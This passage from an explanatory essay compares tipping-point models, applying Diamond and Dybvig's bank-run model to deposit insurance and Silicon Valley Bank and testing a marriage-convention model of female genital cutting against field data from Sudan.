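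Several models together might well explain the trench truces better than one. Axelrod's payoffs could apply to the gunners, Gelman's to ordinary infantry, and a third set to elite units that wanted to fight. But this approach would still require evidence about which soldiers had which payoffs, and that evidence would probably provide most of the explanation. Axelrod's theory shows how enemies could have kept a truce without trusting or liking each other, but Ashworth's history explains much better why they did so in some places and not in others.

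### How a sound bank can fail

Payoffs are easier to check when a contract states them, as with bank deposits. A bank lets its customers withdraw their money at any time, but lends much of it to borrowers who take years to repay. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this arrangement can benefit everybody and still collapse simply because people expect it to.

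Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example in which 100 depositors each put $1 in a bank. A dollar invested until the end becomes $2, but is worth only $1 if the bank cashes in the investment early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones.

People who invested on their own would get $1 if they needed the money early and $2 otherwise. The bank offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. The bank pays slightly less on average ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but cautious people may prefer it because it pays more when they need the money most.

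If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank pays out $32. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 about $1.81 each. The table shows what happens if more people withdraw.

| People who withdraw early | Amount left for each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

Depositors who don't need their money early should wait if they expect 56 or fewer withdrawals and withdraw if they expect 57 or more. So there are two equilibria with a tipping point between them, as in the hockey league where players feared ridicule. In one, only the 25 who need their money early withdraw. In the other, everybody does, and the bank fails even though its investments were sound.

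Withdrawing resembles pressing red in the button dilemma, but it costs money and is less safe. A depositor who withdraws while the others wait gives up 53 cents. If everybody withdraws, the bank runs out of money. If it pays people in the order they arrive, the first 78 get their full $1.28, the next gets 16 cents and the last 21 get nothing.

Diamond thinks a bank run usually starts with something nearly everyone sees, because it requires a large change in expectations. A newspaper report that a bank is in trouble could start one, even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect others to act on it. He suggests that banks have a reason to build large lobbies, since passers-by who see a queue in the street may think a run has started.

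### Removing the bad equilibrium

A bank could prevent the run in this example by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. Those who wait would then be sure of their $1.81, so nobody would have a reason to rush. American banks often suspended withdrawals in this way before deposit insurance existed. But the number of people who need cash varies in real life, and if 35 people needed it, ten would go without.

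Deposit insurance avoids this problem. If the government guarantees $1.81 to everyone who waits, anyone who doesn't need the money early does better by waiting, whatever the other depositors do, so the bad equilibrium disappears. If people believe the guarantee, only 25 withdraw early, the bank can pay everyone, and the government pays nothing.

The guarantee is expensive only if it fails to reassure people. If 60 withdraw anyway, the bank has $46.40 for the 40 who waited but owes them about $72.50, and the government has to pay the difference of about $26. Diamond argues that governments can make this promise more credibly than private insurers because they can raise taxes.

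The history of American banking broadly supports this argument. More than 9,000 banks failed in the four years before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine failed that year. Insurance wasn't the only cause of the drop, though, because in March 1933 the government had closed every bank and let only those it judged sound reopen.

The bank runs of 2023 started largely among uninsured depositors. At Silicon Valley Bank in California, about 94% of deposits by value were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the limit of $250,000 per depositor. On 8 March the bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion from selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The government then guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. It didn't extend the guarantee to First Republic Bank, which continued to lose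 deposits and failed on 1 May.

### When the investments are bad

Diamond's example also leaves out investment losses. The investments in it always double, so a run can only be a panic, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had lost money on its bonds because rising interest rates had lowered their value. We can add losses to the model by changing what each invested dollar is worth at the end, while keeping the bank's promise of $1.28 to people who withdraw early.

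| Final value of each dollar left invested | What each person who waits gets if 25 withdraw | Share of withdrawals that triggers a run |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.81 | 56% |
| $1.50 | $1.36 | 34% |
| $1.20 | $1.09 | Withdrawing is better from the start |

In the middle row the bank can survive, but a much smaller scare will destroy it. In the bottom row depositors should withdraw even if they expect nobody else to panic. Losses from bad investments can leave a bank much more vulnerable to fear, so both can contribute to the same run. It is hard to tell which row best describes Silicon Valley Bank, because many of its customers were technology companies that shared investors and heard the same warnings.

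Some people who withdraw early are well informed. In an interview with the Olin Blog (2017), Dybvig described international depositors who had watched a bank closely and taken out their money just before it closed. Their care helped them but caused serious trouble for the regulators.

Losses also change the cost of insurance. In the bottom row, the government has promised 75 people a total of $136, but the bank's investments will bring in only $81.60, so the government must pay the remaining $54.40 even though nobody panicked. Insured depositors also have little reason to watch what the bank does with their money. Chicago Booth notes that the bank may then take excessive risks because it knows a risky investment won't set off a run.

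Leaving losses out of the model can distort advice on other policies too. Dybvig said in the same interview that the model shows a drawback of higher capital requirements. They make banks rely more on shareholders' money and less on deposits, which would limit the banks' ability to provide cash on demand. But a major purpose of capital is to absorb losses, and a model without losses leaves out that benefit.

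### Cutting as a marriage convention

Another tipping model has guided attempts to end female genital cutting, which means removing or injuring part of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and fatal complications in childbirth. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that it continues because it is a convention, in which each family cuts its daughters because the others do and because it fears that an uncut daughter won't find a husband.

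Mackie compared female genital cutting with foot-binding in China, which lasted for centuries, then disappeared quickly. Chinese families formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. If cutting is also a convention, a public pledge by enough families might end it in the same way.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*. Their manuscript *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* presents a simple version of the model. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Suppose a successful marriage is worth 10 to a family and cutting reduces its payoff by 4.

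| Share of families that cut | Average payoff from cutting | Average payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 0% | −4 | 10 |

If every family cuts, a family that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 6 to 0. But if just over 30% of families stop together, the others do better to follow, and every family ends up with 10. The pledge has to be public because the remaining families won't stop unless they know that others have.

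Development agencies spend millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this idea. Their staff usually start with local projects and try to persuade families one by one. Once they think they have persuaded enough, they hold a large celebration at which these families declare that they will no longer cut their daughters. The staff hope that other families will then stop without further persuasion.

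### Henna on the toenails

The model predicts that communities will end up with cutting rates close to either 0% or 100%. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They worried that parents might not answer questions honestly, so they looked for traces of henna on girls' toenails. Families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her early childhood. The traces last for several weeks.

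Girls in Gezira are usually cut by the end of the summer holiday before they start school. Photographers therefore took pictures of new pupils' feet, and doctors at routine medical examinations asked whether the girls had been "purified", the usual local term for cutting. The researchers collected data on about 2,300 girls.

One community had an estimated rate of 100%. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't. A statistical model that let every community have its own rate fitted the data far better than one that sorted them into high and low groups.

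A community might still contain two groups that rarely intermarry, one where everybody cuts their daughters and another where nobody does. Efferson and colleagues looked for such groups by testing 2,260 adults with a task that measures how readily people associate cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two groups with opposite conventions should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster, with many people near the middle.

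A community partway through abandoning cutting would also have a middling rate. But the model predicts quick change once a community passes the tipping point, so it would be surprising if nearly all 45 communities were partway through at once.

The study is strong evidence against the simple model in this part of Sudan, but it doesn't show that marriage is irrelevant. The researchers surveyed 2,458 adults, and in every community some said their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practices, while others said theirs wouldn't. Marriage may also matter more elsewhere. In an analysis of 13 African countries, Wagner (2013) found that women who had been cut were 40% more likely to marry, although their families may also have differed in other ways.

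### Different families, different thresholds

Later work suggests the mistake may have been to treat all families as alike. In Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point*, a researcher who has studied data on five generations of women says nearly every household has a different tendency to cut. One might stop once half the community has, while another might wait for 70%.

In a hypothetical community of ten families, two would stop cutting whatever the others did. The other eight would stop once the share of families that had stopped reached 20%, 30%, 60%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%. After the first two stop, the family with a 20% threshold does too, followed by the one with a 30% threshold. That brings the share to 40%, but the next family needs 60%, so the community stays a mixture of cutting and non-cutting families, even though eight of the ten are influenced by the others.

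The results from Sudan therefore count against a single tipping point shared by everyone, but not against social influence in general. Whether families' thresholds differ also affects which families a programme should try to persuade. If it wins over the two families with thresholds of 60%, the share of families that have stopped cutting rises to 60% and stalls again. If it wins over the two most reluctant families instead, the share also rises to 60%, but the two families with thresholds of 60% then follow, and after them the families at 70% and 80%, until nobody cuts.

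The University of Zurich warned that public declarations may simply gather families already inclined to stop cutting. In the example, a celebration attended only by the four families that had already stopped would change nothing. Real families may also have reasons for cutting that no number of pledges would affect, such as a belief that their religion requires it.

Families can also have more than two options. Young and coauthors, in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, study Somalia, where many families are moving from an extremely invasive form of cutting to a milder one. Like the padded cap in the hockey example, the milder form might help people abandon the original practice altogether. Or it might become the new convention and last just as long. A model that allows only cutting or not cutting can't distinguish these outcomes.

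None of this shows that pledge programmes fail. Efferson told Dewedar, a science journalist, that the researchers hadn't tested any interventions and so couldn't say one was more effective than another.

### Why the bank model did better

The simplicity of the depositors' choice doesn't explain why the bank model did better. The choice about cutting is nearly as binary, since a family can choose a milder procedure much as a depositor can withdraw part of an account. Soldiers had more options, such as holding their fire at breakfast and shooting in the afternoon, but adding those options to Axelrod's game wouldn't establish whether they had any reason to shoot.

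Payoffs explain more of the difference. A bank's contract states what each depositor should receive, and nearly everyone prefers more money to less. An outsider can't find the value of a marriage or a religious duty in a contract, and it varies from family to family. Axelrod and Gelman used the same history to work out the payoffs in the trenches, but disagreed about whether shooting helped the soldiers.

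Insurance also works even if the model is wrong about why people run. Insured depositors have no reason to hurry, whether they fear a panic or bad investments. Insurance is therefore a dependable policy, but its success is weak evidence for Diamond and Dybvig's explanation in particular. Similarly, British commanders in the First World War had no theory of truces when they first ordered raids to show the French that they were doing their part, but the raids ended the truces anyway.

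The case for public pledges depends much more on the model. A pledge doesn't pay families to stop or punish them for continuing, so it can change the behaviour of those who haven't signed only if they care what others do. A better test than looking at cutting rates alone would be to persuade similar numbers of families in two randomly chosen sets of communities, but hold a public declaration in only one set. If Mackie was right, cutting among families that never took part in the programme should then fall further in the communities with a declaration.
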